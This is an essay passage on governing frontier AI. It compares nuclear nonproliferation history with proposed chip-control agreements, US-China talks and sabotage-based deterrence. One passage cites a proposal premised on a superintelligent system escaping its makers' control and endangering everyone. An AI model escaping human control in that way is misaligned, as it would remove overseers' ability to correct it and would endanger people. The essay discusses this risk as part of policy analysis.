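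Copying can defeat chip controls much sooner than falling requirements can. Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, anyone with a modest number of chips can use it, however strictly governments control the training of the next one. Chip controls do little to prevent harms that a few copies could cause unless developers also secure their weights and governments restrict the release of dangerous models. Those restrictions would have to apply in China as well, since a Chinese company such as Z.ai could otherwise release the kind of model that American companies had to keep private.

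## Why states accepted nuclear controls and whether they would accept them for AI

Chip controls can't hold back dangerous models for long unless both the United States and China restrain their own developers, and neither can force the other. Governments faced a similar problem after 1945. Their first attempt, the Baruch Plan, would have restrained every country, and it failed. The NPT succeeded two decades later, but it let the countries that already had the bomb keep it.

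### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan in June 1946. It kept the Acheson-Lilienthal report's idea that an international authority should run every dangerous nuclear activity. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the authority was working.

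The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to the order of the steps. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

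A different order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, writes in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Gromyko recalled decades later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, while American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

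### What the NPT gave each side

By the 1960s both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. In 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of a treaty, which opened for signature the following year.

The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members received two promises in return for giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that have the technology to share it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

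Suppliers could start keeping the first promise immediately. The United States had offered reactors and training since President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The offer helped win support for inspections, but *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series Hatz co-wrote, notes that the offer also accelerated proliferation in some cases.

The disarmament promise has achieved less. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons, more than when they signed the Nonproliferation Treaty. They have since dismantled most of them, but New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, has expired.

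For many countries, the larger benefits came from outside the treaty. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in its own bloc. All 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a regional ban, which gave neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil less reason to fear each other. Countries that broke the rules risked sanctions or, as in Iraq and Syria, an Israeli air strike.

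Such promises can fail. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for economic help and security assurances from countries including Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

### Lack of interest or lack of opportunity

Nuclear weapons have spread far more slowly than experts expected. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President John F. Kennedy that eight more countries might have them within ten years: Australia, China, West Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. By 1973 only China and Israel had them. India and South Africa followed, and the other four never built a bomb. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten further candidates, but only three more countries have built a bomb since.

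Robichaud thinks states accepted nuclear controls mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Montgomery gives the examples of Australia, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany, which explored the idea, and Brazil and Argentina, which ran limited programmes. None of them seems to have had a clear reason to go further. Kemp's study of centrifuges supports this view, since most countries that mastered the technology stopped before building weapons.

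The evidence that pressure works comes from countries that wanted the bomb more. In the mid-1970s South Korea gave up its plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Taiwan promised to stop similar work in the same decade, then quietly resumed it. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA defected, and the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Both governments depended on American protection. Pressure worked much less well on North Korea and on Pakistan, whose leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said his people would eat grass if they had to in order to get the bomb.

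Lack of interest and outside pressure are hard to separate as explanations. Montgomery admits that motivation is difficult to study, and a government that gave in to pressure may later say it never much wanted the bomb. A security guarantee can also work through both, because it reduces an ally's need for a bomb and gives the protector something to take away. Still, most countries that could have built a bomb and did not probably lacked interest, while pressure and denial mattered for a smaller number of determined ones.

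The nuclear precedent is discouraging for AI, because almost every government and large company wants capable models. There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, which did much to create the taboo against nuclear weapons. But far fewer countries want to train a frontier model than want to use one. If a government can rent a good model on reliable terms, it has less reason to build its own. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power.

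### The 2026 review conference

NPT members usually meet every five years to review the treaty. Their eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, as the previous two had.

The immediate cause of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's failure to reach consensus was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

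*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes this as a deadlock over a single regional issue and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But a compromise on Iran would have saved only a weak document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) shows that the biggest changes to the draft were in the section on disarmament. An early version called for a successor to New START and a halt to the production of fissile material for weapons, and criticised the expansion of arsenals. The final draft omitted all of this, along with a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments while publicly accusing one another of endangering the treaty.

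Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their commitments if the five neglected their own. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* blames "inattention, intransigence, and ineptitude" for the treaty's condition, though it finds that members still voice support for the treaty. The failure does not change anyone's legal obligations, and members will meet again in 2031.

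Nearly all the members have stayed in the treaty for decades without getting the disarmament they were promised. They probably value it mainly for other reasons, such as confidence that their neighbours will not build bombs. Negotiators of an AI agreement could not count on the same patience, because most countries that gave up frontier AI would lose something they want.

### Restraining newcomers and restraining leaders

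Nonproliferation keeps newcomers from getting a weapon, while arms control limits the countries that already have one. The NPT is mostly a nonproliferation treaty, and the American-Soviet missile treaties were arms control. A limit on AI scaling would need features of both. The developers closest to a dangerous model have the most chips, so a rule that restrained only newcomers would miss the main source of danger.

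| | Nonproliferation | Arms control | A limit on AI scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Countries without the weapon | Countries that have it | Leading developers and everyone behind them |
| Why they accept it | Protection, technology and confidence about neighbours | Their rival accepts the same limit | Leaders need a matching limit, and others need benefits |
| Who can punish a cheat | Suppliers and major powers | Mainly the rival | Suppliers in most cases, but mainly the rival if the cheat is the United States or China |

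*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case in which major powers had agreed to verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that the major powers considered inferior to nuclear ones. It had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Outer Space Treaty banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither superpower much wanted. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

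Later treaties did limit the superpowers' main nuclear weapons, but they did so by capping how many each side could have. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, an additional warhead was worth little. A more capable AI model, however, may be worth a great deal to whoever gets it first.

Their test is arguably too strict, since almost any weapon has some substitute. The major powers also stopped nuclear test explosions in the 1990s, which limits the development of new warheads, but by then the United States and Russia had each carried out hundreds of tests and could rely partly on computer simulations. Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far when they say that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as the IAEA's, because American and Soviet inspectors were stationed at each other's missile plants. They are still right on their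 main point that no leading power has agreed to stop improving its most promising military technology while that technology was advancing quickly, which is what a cap on frontier training would require.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for the most advanced AI. It proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. The cartel would require a way to distinguish the two, which nobody has yet found.

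Leaders might accept a cap if they came to fear the next model more than falling behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement for that situation. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI worldwide, including in the United States and China, on the grounds that a superintelligent system could escape its makers' control and endanger everyone.

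### Three bargains for AI

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To comply, a state would have to regulate frontier developers and track chips. A state that fell short could qualify later. Belfield expects members to enforce the rule partly out of self-interest, because none of them would want to supply a "compute haven" whose lax rules attracted developers.

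O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts more emphasis on sharing benefits. Besides regulating their own developers and keeping high-risk systems from outsiders, members would help countries that would otherwise gain little from frontier AI. Each country could choose its form of help, such as subsidised use of models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients involved in the design from the start, because many developing countries feel that the IAEA's assistance fell short of its promises.

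The "NPT+" that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe would keep advanced AI within a small group of powers. The group would agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else with access to AI services.

| | China | States without chip industries | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Foreign chips if it accepts oversight | Chips if they regulate developers and track chips | Chips, in return for risk assessments and audits |
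| Chips for Peace | Possible membership | A choice of benefits | Common safety standards across members |
| NPT+ | A place among the leaders | AI services, but not the technology | Freedom to keep scaling, if based in a leading country |

Belfield points out that his agreement would be less hostile to China than the present controls, which offer it no way to qualify. But China has recently limited imports of American chips, and foreign chips will become less valuable to it as its own industry grows. China's leaders would also have to trust the United States to keep selling, although American policy on chip sales has changed often. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join, but warns that China's absence would seriously weaken the scheme if Chinese chipmaking succeeds.

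NPT+ requires the least of China, so China would probably find it the easiest to accept. For the same reason, it would do little to limit scaling. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that it leaves the leading powers much freedom over their own AI infrastructure. They think it could be enough if developers learn to make advanced systems safe and then have little reason to take further risks. If each more powerful model remains worth the risk, fewer countries would be taking that risk, but the danger would continue.

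Among states without chip industries, Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, to resent new conditions. Both can already bargain directly with Washington. CNAS recommends continuing to build data centres with both countries, under safeguards that would also keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. The Carnegie Endowment favours ranking countries in tiers and using chips to win over "geopolitical swing states". Such deals reward friendship with the United States more than safe development, as India's nuclear exemption did. Countries that can get chips this way have little reason to accept inspectors as well.

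Poorer countries would gain most from O'Keefe's plan if richer members paid for it. But a recipient could take chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. Access over the internet avoids that problem because the provider can cut it off, but the recipient might not want to depend on it for the same reason. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material to hold back, so Hatz and her co-author suggest that members agree in advance on dangerous capabilities that would trigger restrictions, and let development continue until tests find one. This might be a fairer bargain, but it depends on tests that don't yet work well enough.

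Private companies would not sign any of these agreements, but they would have to follow the resulting rules. A developer would have to disclose more and might have to wait for approval before a large training run. In return, its competitors would face the same rules, which would help a company that wants to be careful but fears losing customers. Chip sellers would gain much less and would lose buyers. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that companies eager to sell to excluded countries tend to weaken this kind of regime, especially when the danger seems to have passed.

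O'Keefe's plan works best if private companies build the most advanced models and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments would find it harder to restrain a project of their own, or a company they considered essential to national security.

### What the United States and China have agreed

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House published nearly the same terms but called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *China, US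 to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs.

According to the same report, Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. The two leaders planned to meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States.

Neither government has announced a limit on training, an exchange of information about chips, or inspections. The United States tightened its chip controls in November, when its rule on foreign data centres took effect.

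The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the NPT in 1968 and agreed on the first limits to their own missiles in 1972. The hotline did not cause the later agreements, but it is a hopeful precedent because it shows that rivals can begin with modest steps. The nine years between the hotline and the missile limits would be a long time for AI, though. If the training compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, it would fall about ten-million-fold over that period.

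### Penalties and sabotage

When the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. The Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud judges that sanctions have a mixed record against determined states but have deterred others. For AI, the veto would be a bigger obstacle, because the two countries whose compliance matters most, the United States and China, both have one.

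The main penalty O'Keefe proposes is expulsion, which would cut a state off from members' chips and models. This would be a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, but less of one to China. The other members could hardly use it against the United States, which controls much of the technology.

The leading powers could still punish each other for cheating by abandoning the agreement. That threat was a reasonable deterrent in missile agreements, since a few dozen hidden warheads made little difference between countries with thousands. But an AI developer that secretly continued training for six months might gain a lead that its rival could not easily close, especially if the new model sped up further research.

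In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on the training run. They could end by bombing the data centres. Since every major power could do this, the argument goes, none would try to gain such a lead.

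The proposal to deter rival AI projects by threatening sabotage needs no treaty, and large data centres are easy to find and damage. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can recognise. With AI, governments would have to judge from intelligence reports when a rival's project had gone too far, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage also may not set a project back far, since a developer can keep copies of a partly trained model at several sites.

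Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Syria did not rebuild its reactor after Israel destroyed it in 2007. Iraq reacted to the bombing of its Osirak reactor by enriching uranium in secret. Montgomery notes that knowledge of the Khan network's centrifuges helped saboteurs in Iran. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged many of the centrifuges there, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. After Iran was bombed in 2025, inspectors lost track of its uranium. A threat to attack data centres would similarly give governments a reason to hide the chips they would be asked to declare under an agreement.

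### The fairness objection

Many states without nuclear weapons see the NPT as a bargain between haves and have-nots that the nuclear-armed states have only partly kept. Critics expect the same of AI controls. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement he proposes could look arrogant and unfair, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think there is probably no way for an NPT+ to avoid dividing states into unequal classes.

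Computing power is already unevenly distributed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries host public cloud sites with the processors used for AI. For most other countries, downloading a model that someone else has trained is one of the few ways to run AI without depending on a foreign provider.

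Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions on downloadable models would deepen this dependence and push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. He proposes keeping such models available while building safeguards into the chips that run them, under an international body similar to the IAEA. His examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total danger. The safeguards he prefers are years from widespread use. His objection is strongest against rules that take away models people already rely on, and weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, because hardly any country could carry out such runs.

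Unfair rules are also harder to enforce. Washington needs Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates to stop chips from being passed on, and they have less reason to help if the rules benefit only others. A cap that also bound American and Chinese companies would be easier to defend than the NPT's permanent division between states that are allowed nuclear weapons and states that are not. It would still preserve the leaders' advantage, since they would keep the chips and models they already had.
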